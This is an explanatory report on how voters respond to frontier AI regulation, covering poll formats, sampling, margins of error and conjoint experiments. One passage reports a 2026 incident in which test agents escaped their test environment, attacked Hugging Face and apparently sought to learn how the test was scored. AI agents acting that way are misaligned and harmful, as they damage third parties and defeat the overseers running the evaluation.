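# Public opinion on frontier AI regulation: how voters respond to threat claims, rival fears and detailed policy

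## What are voters asked to judge, and how is their opinion measured?

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws and official rules that bind developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Supporters usually propose several rules together, as a policy package. Pollsters, most of them American, have asked the public about such regulation for several years and regularly find large majorities in favour. These majorities are hard to interpret because few voters ever read a policy package. Voters hear that China will win the AI race, that nobody can stop the technology or that it could kill everyone, and their answers depend partly on which of these claims they have in mind and on how the question is asked.

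Seven kinds of rule recur in the proposals.

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | The developer checks a model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, before the public can use it. |
| Audits | An outside body examines the developer's tests, security and internal controls. |
| Incident reporting | The developer tells a public authority, within a deadline, when a system causes or nearly causes serious harm. |
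| Licensing | The developer needs the state's permission to train or release a model. |
| Compute thresholds | The other duties begin only when a model's training uses more than a fixed amount of computation. |
| Liability | The developer pays damages when its system injures someone. |
| Export controls | Sellers of advanced chips or models need permission to ship them to certain countries. |

The European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in 2024, combines several of these. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act also prohibits some practices outright, including some biometric surveillance. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025)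 cites the Act for these prohibitions. The paper divides AI policy into softer measures, which slow development without direct enforcement, and stronger ones, which ban it, and it analyses a 2023 US survey that asked about slowing and banning. A duty to test, report and submit to audits fits neither category, and a respondent's support for slowing AI down does not show what they think of compute thresholds.

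"Regulation" can also mean rules that don't specifically target frontier models. For example, according to Mountain Media News' *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence*, Colorado's AI law requires the makers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. A respondent who asks for "more regulation of AI" may want a law like this, limits on data centres, or protection for children who use chatbots.

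### Technical rules, short arguments

*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes two people interviewed by the Associated Press in the autumn of 2026 whose remarks contain the main short arguments in the debate over AI. Nobody in the article mentioned audits. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, talked about "Terminator", the film in which robots turn on humanity. The film is an example of a threat frame, a presentation that stresses a danger, whether from AI, from its makers or from a rival. Theusch also described his own lack of control, saying "It's going to evolve." This is an inevitability claim, which holds that advanced AI will arrive whatever governments do. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, complained of leaders who say of China that "they're doing it, so we have to do it". She was rejecting the race argument, which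 holds that restraint at home hands the lead to a competitor. President Donald Trump has used that argument to dismiss calls for more regulation, saying the United States must keep its edge over China, according to Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*.

The rules are technical, but the arguments about them are short and simple. Candidates sometimes use an analogy to explain the rules. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the US Senate in November 2026, called for an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration to evaluate frontier models before release, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally which AI risks*. The analogy covers both pre-release testing and licensing, but to understand it, a voter needs to know only that the government checks medicines before anyone can sell them.

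Political scientists use the terms frame, heuristic and cue to describe how people form opinions on policies they know little about. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that gives one consideration more weight than others. Bullock and colleagues cite an experiment by Heinrich and Witko (2024) in which a frame about automation replacing jobs raised support for AI regulation, but only among people who knew more about technology. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that replaces detailed study. Alvanetta Alexander, a nurse in Georgia, used one when she told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that companies left to regulate themselves "regulate toward their own interest". She judged AI rules by what she knew of self-regulation in general. A cue is a signal that a voter can use as a shortcut, such as the position of a party or an industry. For a Republican who knows nothing about a bill except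 that Trump opposes it, his opposition is the cue. The central dispute in research on low-information voting (voting or forming a policy view with little knowledge of the policy's content) is whether these shortcuts lead people to the policy they would choose if they knew more.

Salience is how much an issue matters to a voter compared with other issues. A voter can hold a firm opinion on AI but choose candidates based on other issues. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to make AI a priority, but still place it behind inflation and the economy.

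Another problem is the nonattitude, an answer to a survey question on which the respondent has no settled view. Surveys that offer "not sure" give some idea of how common this is. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, asked in February and March whether AI would be good or bad for the country. Among people who do not use AI, 23% chose "not sure", compared with 5% of heavy users. Without that option, many of those non-users would presumably have picked an answer anyway, and the results would not distinguish their guesses from settled views.

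Later message tests presented respondents with a 2026 event as a concrete example of the threat frame. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share models and data. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had been testing the agents' hacking skills and believed they were sealed off. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. METR thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the test's scoring worked. Most people will have seen a shorter account, such as Pointer's single sentence saying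 that the agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company.

### Five ways of asking

The simplest way to measure opinion is to ask people to rate one item on a scale. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked how important it is for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 43% of adults said extremely or very important and 22% said not too or not at all important. Such a question is good for tracking opinion over time if its wording stays the same, but it cannot show what people would give up. In September 2026, a poll by the AP-NORC Center, run jointly by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, asked people to rate at least six possible aims of government policy on AI, and respondents could rate all of them "extremely important".

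Agree/disagree items give respondents a statement and ask whether they agree with it. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports an Ipsos poll in which 63% of American adults agreed that products and services using AI "make me nervous". The format's known weakness is acquiescence. Some respondents agree with almost any statement, particularly if they have not thought about the matter before, so the format records support from people who have no real opinion. Careful pollsters check for this by giving half of the sample the opposite statement and comparing the results. Annenberg avoids the problem by naming the alternatives, asking whether government has done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI.

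A forced choice makes respondents pick between two positions. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, conducted on 15–18 May 2026, in which 80% said that regulation should put protecting the public interest first and 19% chose promoting innovation. About half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll rated innovation a highly important aim. The two results come from different samples four months apart, but they do not conflict, because many people value innovation and would still put it second.

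A forced choice measures priorities by removing the answer "both". The October 2026 poll in Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026) made respondents choose between more government regulation and companies regulating themselves. Julie Durham, a Republican from Toccoa, told the paper that "it's got to be dual". In the same Fox News survey, 51% wanted the federal government to carry a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation and 54% wanted the technology industry to. Some respondents therefore wanted both, and they could say so because Fox asked about each separately. The writer of a forced choice also decides which options to set against each other, and a question that pairs caution with safety and speed with beating China strongly influences the answers.

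None of these three formats can show that an argument changes minds. To test that, researchers use a randomised message test, in which they randomly assign people to read different messages and then ask everyone the same question. The treatment effect is how much the message changes the average answer. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 voters read a paragraph about AI agents breaking into a company's computers, and another 1,000 read about something unrelated. If 66% of the first group and 60% of the second then support licensing, the estimated treatment effect is 6 percentage points. With groups of this size, chance could move the estimate by about 4 points either way, so the true effect plausibly lies between 2 and 10 points.

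Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the paragraph, so the researcher can say that the paragraph caused the 6-point difference. The test doesn't show whether voters would come across the paragraph outside a survey, whether they would still think the same a week later, or how the difference would change once an opponent replied.

A conjoint experiment measures how each feature of a policy package affects people's choices. Respondents see two proposals side by side, choose one, then see another pair, while a computer varies the features of each proposal at random. For example, the proposals might differ in who checks the developer and in what the law costs each household, with every combination appearing equally often.

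| Proposal (invented) | Share of times respondents choose it |
|---|---|
| Outside audits, no cost | 68% |
| Outside audits, $100 a year | 56% |
| Company checks itself, no cost | 46% |
| Company checks itself, $100 a year | 30% |

The marginal mean of a feature is how often respondents choose proposals containing it, averaged over everything else that varies. The neutral point is 50%, since one proposal in each pair must win. Respondents chose outside audits 68% of the time when they were free and 56% when they cost $100, so the marginal mean for outside audits is (68 + 56) / 2 = 62%. For self-checks it is (46 + 30) / 2 = 38%. The marginal mean is 57% for free proposals and 43% for those costing $100. Outside audits therefore add 24 points over self-checks, while the $100 cost takes away 14, and respondents chose outside audits at $100 more often than free self-checks.

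That 62% is not the share of voters who support audits, because someone who dislikes both proposals still has to choose one. The result also depends on the range of features, and a cost of $1,000 would probably have moved the auditor to second place. A minority with very strong feelings can pull a marginal mean above 50% even when most people mildly prefer the opposite. Respondents in a conjoint experiment also compare details that hardly any voter sees laid out in a table before an election.

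### Who answers, and who pays

Even the best question format is of little use if the respondents don't represent the public. A probability panel begins with a random draw from something close to a list of the whole population. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025) explains that Pew mails invitations to a random sample of postal addresses and asks the adult with the next birthday in each household to join. For its August 2024 survey, Pew approached 5,961 panel members and 5,410 answered, a response rate of 91%. The rate falls to 3% when it also counts everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Because refusals can skew even a randomly recruited panel, pollsters weight the results to correct what they can. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) lists age, gender, region, race, education and the 2024 presidential vote as weighting variables.

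Opt-in panels consist of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. They are cheap and quick, and much of the polling on AI relies on them. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, drew on several commercial panels and gave respondents weights between 0.13 and 2.36, so one person's answers could count about 18 times as much as another's. Weighting by age or education cannot remove differences in how much people use the internet. These differences may matter more than usual in polls on AI. In the Annenberg survey, 35% of people who do not use AI expected its effect on the country to be very negative, compared with 16% of heavy users, so a panel with too few non-users would make the public look less worried than it is.

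The margin of error is how far a result could be off because of chance in who was sampled, usually at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample and a share near one half, it is about 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. That formula gives 2.1 points for the 2,140 people in the September AP-NORC poll. AP-NORC reports 2.9, because weighting and panel design make a real sample less precise than a simple random one. Statisticians call this loss of precision the design effect. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) puts it at 1.68, so its 1,330 interviews carry about as much information as 790 from a simple random sample. Margins are larger for subgroups. In a July 2026 poll, AP-NORC (2026) had a margin of 3.7 points for all adults and 8.2 for its 256 independents, so a six-point "shift" among independents may be due to chance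 alone.

Margins of error are less trustworthy for opt-in samples, because the simple formula for calculating them assumes random selection, and people choose to join an opt-in panel. In April 2025, the polling firm Noble Predictive Insights surveyed 2,527 registered voters through an opt-in panel and text messages. It reported a margin of 2.0 points, which is what that formula gives for a sample of this size.

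A poll's margin of error doesn't account for sponsor effects, which are differences in results that trace back to who paid for the poll. These can arise without dishonesty, because the client chooses the topics, approves the wording and decides which findings to release. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, appears on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in frontier development. Sometimes the choice of sample affects the results more than the wording does. Segye Ilbo's *美 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야"*, a South Korean newspaper's account of an Axios story, reports that 83% of respondents in a Hart Research poll want the next Democratic presidential candidate to refuse money from AI companies. The 3,011 respondents were likely Democratic primary voters in six early-voting states, and the results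 were presented to party strategists at an event organised by Who Decides, a group that favours regulation. The figure may well be accurate for those voters, but it doesn't measure opinion in the country as a whole.

### Opinion in the autumn of 2026

The AP-NORC poll of 24–28 September 2026, which surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability panel, is among the better readings available. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% think AI is developing too fast in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% called the pace about right and 8% too slow. About 8 in 10 said it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said so of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with other countries such as China. Pointer's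 article for The Epoch Times changed the meaning of the innovation figure by saying that about half of respondents "think the government's support is about promoting technological innovation", which turns a rating of importance into a belief about what the government is doing.

YouGov (2026), which uses an opt-in panel, found on 9–11 May that 71% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast. At the end of the month, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said so, a gap of 5 points. AP-NORC later found a gap of 22 points. The parties may have moved apart over a summer of hacking incidents and presidential statements, but the two organisations also used different samples and question wording, and these polls alone are not enough to separate the explanations.

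In a newer poll with similar results, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos questioned 2,545 adults from a probability panel on 9–13 October. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% said AI is bad for society and 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The fuller text on The Pulse of NH, a New Hampshire news site, adds that two-thirds said the federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI, while 22% said it is doing about the right amount.

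Polls with different wordings find that two-thirds majority. Navigator, a progressive polling project, found in October that 66% want more regulation, up 6 points since December 2025, and 12% want less. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% said that government has done too little. In the Georgia poll, which the University of Georgia conducted by telephone with 1,000 likely voters on 7–15 October, nearly 7 in 10 preferred more government regulation to self-regulation. The answer barely changes across these sponsors, samples and wordings, so the general sentiment is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them.

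Trust in politicians is harder to measure. AP-NORC found that 39% of respondents trust neither party on AI, while the ABC poll found 49%. The answer options may explain part of the gap. Nearly 2 in 10 of AP-NORC's respondents said they trust both parties equally, whereas Democrats, Republicans and neither account for nearly all responses in the ABC poll.

In all these general questions, respondents give up nothing by agreeing. David Byler, head of research at Noble Predictive Insights, gave this explanation for his own firm's results. He said that most people do not work in AI and that a person with an ordinary job loses nothing when the government restricts it, so for anyone at all worried, there is only an upside. The industry's supporters would answer that everyone loses when progress slows, but respondents do not hear that argument when pollsters ask only whether there should be more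 regulation.

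## Do voters support specific AI rules or only regulation in general?

Voters back most of the specific AI rules that pollsters describe to them, often by majorities close to the two-thirds who want more regulation in general. But when people compare proposals, they pay more attention to a rule's purpose than to how it works, and the share who choose a rule depends heavily on the alternative offered.

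### Purpose counts for more than design

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment from December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 people in each country from its online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education. For each of nine pairs of proposals, respondents chose one proposal and then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

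The proposals varied in three features, with two options each. A proposal would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Three of the pairs were about AI in the workplace, three about AI in policing and three about AI in warfare. Before each set, respondents read a short text that gave the benefits and the risks about equal space.

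A proposal's purpose had by far the largest effect. Across all countries, respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. They preferred government to firms, and international to national rules, by about 3 points each.

The 12-point gap corresponds to marginal means of about 56% for safety and 44% for innovation. These understate how often respondents chose safety over innovation when the two were paired, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs, which pulls the averages towards 50%. In the remaining pairs, the published figures imply that respondents chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time, and Americans about 65%. Even the American figure is well below the 80% of US voters in the May 2026 Fox News poll who put the public interest ahead of innovation. The wording and samples differ,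 but the poll's single forced choice also gave people nothing else to weigh. Inattention explains little of the difference. About 39% of the study's respondents failed a demanding attention check, but those who passed had only slightly stronger preferences.

The preference for safety was similar in all three domains, at 12 to 14 points. Opinions on who should regulate varied more. Respondents had no clear preference between government and firms on workplace AI, but favoured government by 5 points in policing and 3 in warfare. They also cared more about international rules in warfare (5 points) than in the other two domains (about 2).

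Preferences about who regulates also seem less settled. Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the order of the three domains, and respondents favoured government by 3 to 4 points more in the second and third sets than in the first. This implies a gap of less than one point in the first set. The preference for safety did not change with the order. Because the preference for government appeared only after several rounds of practice, respondents probably formed it during the survey.

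Respondents objected little to any kind of regulation. On the 7-point scale, where 4 is neutral, the least popular combination, in which firms write national rules to promote innovation, scored about 4.5. The most popular, in which governments agree international rules to protect people, scored about 4.8. Some of this support may reflect a habit of ticking the upper half of a scale, since Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did. The ratings would also look like this if many people liked regulation in general but had only weak views on its design.

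The differences between countries are the clearest evidence that general support for regulation reveals little about which rules people want. The table shows each country's average agreement that "AI requires regulation", on a scale of 1 to 7, and the gaps from the experiment in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the second option, and a dagger marks gaps that chance alone could explain.

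| Country | AI requires regulation | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | 1† | 10 | −4 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| United States | 5.40 | 17 | 3 | 0† |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14 | −3† | 7 |
| India | 4.77 | 3† | 2† | 5 |

Chinese and British respondents gave almost the same answer to the general question but preferred different laws. British respondents wanted rules that protect people, while Chinese respondents were nearly indifferent between safety and innovation and cared most that their own government be in charge. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on growth through technology, and that Brazilians and South Africans are more open to private rules because their states are less equipped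 to regulate. The experiment did not test either explanation.

Lundgren and Tallberg also argue that policy in the major powers is out of step with public opinion, and that the current US approach resembles the least popular combination. For American respondents, that argument depends almost entirely on their preferences about the purpose of regulation, because they preferred government to firms by only 3 points and showed no measurable preference between national and international rules.

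Left-right ideology hardly affected these choices, but people who saw AI as a risk had a stronger preference for safety. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional jobs preferred safety by a margin 8.5 points smaller than that of people with none of these. The roughly 3,274 respondents who answered three factual questions about AI correctly wanted safety about as much as everyone else, but they had a stronger preference for government over firms as the regulator.

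The experiment provides limited evidence about frontier AI rules. Lundgren and Tallberg kept the proposals to three features so that people could compare them, and none is a technical instrument such as an audit, a licence or a compute threshold. The domains were work, policing and war, so a respondent who chose "safety" may have been thinking of facial recognition or attack drones. The phrase "safety against AI harms" also presupposes that AI does harm, although the introductory texts gave both sides.

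### The effect of the other option

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is more relevant to frontier regulation. The institute, an American advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10–11 June 2026 and reported a margin of error of 4.2 points. It wrote and ran the survey itself. In the main questions, voters had to choose between two approaches at a time, first for advanced AI and then for data centres in their own community.

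| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| No new data centres or data centres without AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Data centres with AI guardrails or without AI rules | 73% | 6% | 20% |
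| Data centres with AI guardrails or no new data centres | 47% | 38% | 15% |

The first three results fit a single ranking, with standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. The ban would have lasted until research showed that more powerful systems were safe. A survey without forced choices also found more support for regulation than for bans, though on a narrower subject. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that 66% of the public agreed with immediate regulation of AI systems with subjective experience, meaning they can feel, while 31% agreed with bans.

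The 78–8 result deserves some caution. The institute says that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the full wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows no counterargument in the choice between standards and no regulation. Neither option mentioned a cost or a delay. The standards option listed dangers for developers to prevent, including bioweapons and AI that evades human control, but did not specify who would check their work, how, or what the penalty would be.

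Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions, five of them forced choices and three about single proposals. Support was lowest for government tests of national security risks and highest when the alternative was no regulation. Since a majority favoured oversight on all eight questions, the result is unlikely to depend on one phrase. However, the same organisation wrote all eight, and an opponent of oversight would have worded them differently.

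A wide lead for one feature can also shrink when that feature is part of a larger proposal. In the institute's poll, government-led safety standards beat company-led ones by 62% to 24%. When Americans in the conjoint experiment chose between a government proposal and a firms' proposal, government won only about 52% of the time, judging by the published figures. Part of the gap comes from the institute's wording, because its company option had firms judging whether they met their own standards. Even so, many people who prefer government when asked only about who should lead do not choose on that basis when the proposals also differ in other ways.

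Support for a ban on new data centres depended on the alternative offered. When the alternative was data centres without AI rules, 57% of voters chose to allow no new data centres in their community, compared with 38% who chose the same ban, in the same words, when the alternative was data centres with AI guardrails. The share answering "not sure" was also 7 points lower in the second case, and the share choosing the alternative was 26 points higher. The shift is too large to be chance, even if the institute put the two questions to separate halves of its sample.

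This can happen without anyone changing their mind. A voter who likes data centres with guardrails best, a ban second and data centres without rules least would choose the ban in the first question and reject it in the second. The web version of the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* presents this result under the heading "The same ban, two framings", but the two questions gave voters different choices.

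The effect is even larger for frontier AI, although the institute gives it less attention. Support for a ban on more powerful systems was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was mandatory standards, a drop of 42 points. Campaigners for and against a ban could each accurately quote one of these figures, but neither figure alone measures support for a ban.

The AI Policy Institute reads too much into one of the data-centre results. It reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept a local data center offered alongside guardrails", and its press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), gives almost the same figures. But those voters were choosing between data centres with guardrails and data centres without AI rules, so both options allowed the data centre. The 20% who were not sure probably include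 people who wanted neither. When voters could refuse the data centre, Democrats split 44% to 44% and independents 42% to 41%. The overall lead for guardrails came mainly from Republicans, who chose them by 54% to 29%.

It is also unclear why AI guardrails should make a data centre more welcome. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment". The guardrails in the institute's question could include safety requirements, security standards, transparency, protection against extreme risks and help for displaced workers, none of which would reduce a data centre's water use. Some voters may have valued the help for workers. Others may have taken "guardrails" as a sign of responsible management or simply preferred the middle option. The poll results do not show which explanation is right. The Annenberg Public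 Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that 61% of American adults opposed a local data centre when asked about it on its own, in a probability-panel poll from 16 June to 19 July. That is probably the better guide to a local dispute, since a town council can refuse a building permit but has little power to write safety rules for AI models.

The answer options matter just as much in the institute's question on state law. Congress has considered proposals to preempt, or override, state AI rules with federal law. Only 16% of voters said that states should not be allowed to regulate AI. Another 50% would let states regulate until Congress passes a law, 20% would let them regulate without that condition, and 14% were not sure. The institute adds the 50% to the 20% and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. One could equally add the 50%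 to the 16% and conclude that 66% want state regulation to end now or once Congress acts. The 50% may not have considered what happens to state laws when a federal law takes effect. The institute calls full preemption its weakest-performing proposal, but an option offered alongside two others will usually get less support than a proposal that people simply support or oppose.

Support for each policy is lower still when people choose from a longer list. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) asked 1,000 adults on 3–8 June which ideas they would want policymakers to adopt. The most popular idea, a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund payments to all Americans, got 39.9%, and a ban on the use of AI got 17.7%. The shares add up to about 200%, so the average respondent picked about two ideas. No idea won a majority, but only 8.7% chose "do nothing", close to the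 8% who chose no regulation in the institute's poll.

### Simple goals and named rules

The institute's poll also allows a rough comparison between support for simple goals and support for specific rules. Respondents said whether they agreed with three short goal statements and whether they supported eight more specific measures.

| Item | In favour | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goals** | | | |
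| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | 86% | 6% | 9% |
| Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI | 84% | 7% | 10% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies show they can control it | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| **Named measures** | | | |
| Companies must run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for developers | 70% | 14% | 17% |
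| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| Formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Export controls on AI software and hardware | 64% | 16% | 19% |
| A legal basis for the federal AI testing office | 64% | 17% | 20% |
| Government tests for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 26% | 19% |

The off switch was the most popular item in the poll and one of the vaguest, because the question did not specify a mechanism. The AI Policy Institute itself describes three kinds of control that the phrase could cover. A government could restrict access to the chips that frontier systems need, a developer could withdraw or limit a model already in use, or someone could cut a data centre's power and network connection. The first could mean a licensing system for hardware, while the last might need little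 more than a plan and a physical switch. The 86% who agreed did not have to choose between them, and some would surely object to whichever one a legislature picked.

Every named measure had majority support, which counts against the idea that voters like regulation only in the abstract. Support for the measures was 11 to 31 points lower than support for the goals, and opposition was higher. The added detail may not explain this gap, because the questions also differed in format. The goals were presented as agree/disagree statements with no opposing argument, a format that inflates agreement. Each measure came with one argument for it and one against, and the counterarguments alone could account for much of the difference.

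Comparing only the named measures removes that problem, since all of them came with arguments on both sides. Among these, support was not lower for measures described in more detail. The whistleblower question, one of the longest, named the bill's two sponsors and explained how the bill would override non-disclosure agreements, and 69% were in favour. The shorter question on government tests got 59%. Content seems to matter more than length. Support was 12 points higher for a law requiring companies to test their models than for tests by government experts, possibly because some voters dislike giving officials access to private technology. The arguments in the two questions also differed, so this explanation is tentative.

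### Does more detail change the answer?

The poll offers some evidence that added detail makes more voters unsure. Between 9% and 10% were not sure about the goals, compared with 15% to 20% for the named measures. Uncertainty was highest for the federal testing office, at 20% overall and 29% among independents. The question described the office's parent agency, its work and its uncertain legal status. Few voters are likely to have had a view on its legal status before they were asked.

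Respondents may also answer "not sure" because they dislike both options. In the data-centre questions, the share answering "not sure" fell from 22% when the alternative to a ban was no rules to 15% when it was guardrails. The guardrails option had the longer description, so more text does not always produce more uncertainty.

Older research suggests that policy detail might change support little. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, analysed a survey of 3,524 US adults from spring 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Attitudes to AI governance depended on broad values such as individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology. People who expected benefits from AI were more favourable to its use, but those expectations did not drive their views on governing it. Someone who judges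 regulation by such values has little reason to change their answer when a question adds a reporting deadline or a compute threshold.

A German survey suggests that opinion may become more divided once people judge an actual law. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. Interviewers asked whether there should be legal requirements for AI, and separately whether the EU's rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. Support for legal requirements was strongly associated with people's views of the EU's rules and with their political leaning. People who were interested in AI and looked for information were more likely to have heard of the rules. Someone can therefore want regulation and still reject a particular law as too weak or too strong.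 These are associations at one point in time, so they cannot show that learning about the rules changed anyone's mind.

A direct test would vary the detail and keep the arguments, answer options and everything else the same. Researchers could ask a random half of a sample whether developers must test their models before release. The other half would read the same question with added details on which models the rule covers, who runs the tests and what the penalty is. Neither Lundgren and Tallberg nor the institute did this. The conjoint experiment gave every proposal the same amount of detail, and the institute's different wordings changed the alternatives and the arguments along with the description. The same design would work for ballot measures, where voters may read either a one-sentence title or the full text of the law. Researchers should also record which detail each respondent objects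 to, because a voter who rejects the longer version may still want testing but dislike the choice of tester.

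## Does support hold when the rules have a stated cost?

Most Americans still choose AI rules when a pollster adds that the rules would slow innovation. It is unknown whether they would pay for them, because no published survey appears to have attached a sum of money per household to rules on frontier AI. For most of the measures that voters backed in the polls described so far, the polls mentioned no cost of any kind. A harder test would use a costed package, meaning a policy package presented with the money, growth, time or lead over rivals that it would require giving up.

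### Who would pay

AI rules could leave people worse off in four ways. Households would pay higher taxes if the government hired its own testers, or higher prices if developers passed on their compliance costs. The economy could grow more slowly because companies build and adopt new systems later. Delays could also harm some people directly, such as a patient whose medicine arrives two years late. Developers would pay for auditors, extra staff and insurance against lawsuits, and their shareholders would bear any costs the companies could not pass on.

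Opponents of regulation usually stress lost growth and delayed benefits. In the AI Policy Institute's summary of their case, AI is already speeding up drug discovery and widening access to medical and legal expertise, and premature rules would forfeit those gains. Pollsters have mostly asked about this in general terms, as a question about innovation. A few have mentioned liability, taxpayers' money or consumer prices, but without giving figures.

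### Support when rules slow innovation

In March 2025, the polling firm Change Research asked voters to choose between two positions, each with a drawback. According to its *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, 62% wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", while 20% preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if that increased the risk from AI. The sample was 2,299 registered voters, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans chose strict rules, and Democrats were the most likely to do so.

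Gallup found a wider margin in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules.

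Support for rules was 18 points higher in Gallup's poll than in Change Research's, although both questions stated much the same cost. Other differences in wording probably explain much of the gap. Gallup asked about keeping rules, which implied that they already existed, and the alternative was developing AI as fast as possible. Change Research asked about "strict" rules, and the alternative was milder, with "fewer" rules. Gallup also surveyed all adults, while Change Research surveyed registered voters.

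Other pollsters have asked about delay or growth. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a Harris poll in which 77% preferred slower, more careful work by AI companies, "even if that delays breakthroughs". This is the closest any of these polls came to asking about delayed medicines, but the question was about how companies should behave, and a respondent could agree without wanting any law. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports on a choice between growth and children's safety. The organisation campaigns on children's use of media and was opposing a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws.

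In the Fox News poll of May 2026, voters chose between the public interest and innovation, with no stated cost for either option. Balara reports that 66% of voters under 30 put the public interest first, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over, while Democrats and Republicans were only 6 points apart.

| Poll | For rules or caution | For the alternative | Cost attached to rules or caution |
|---|---|---|---|
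| Change Research, March 2025 | 62% | 20% | Slower innovation |
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall), 2025 | 80% | 9% | Slower development of AI |
| Harris (Axios), 2025 | 77% | 23% | Delayed breakthroughs |
| Common Sense Media | 86% | 7% | None, but the alternative promised growth and innovation |
| Fox News (Balara), May 2026 | 80% | 19% | None, but the alternative was promoting innovation |

Support in the table doesn't appear to depend much on whether the question names a cost. Gallup named one and Fox did not, and both found 80% support, but the polls differ in too many other ways to show whether naming a cost has an effect. A pollster could isolate the effect by adding "even if they slow innovation" to the question for a random half of one sample.

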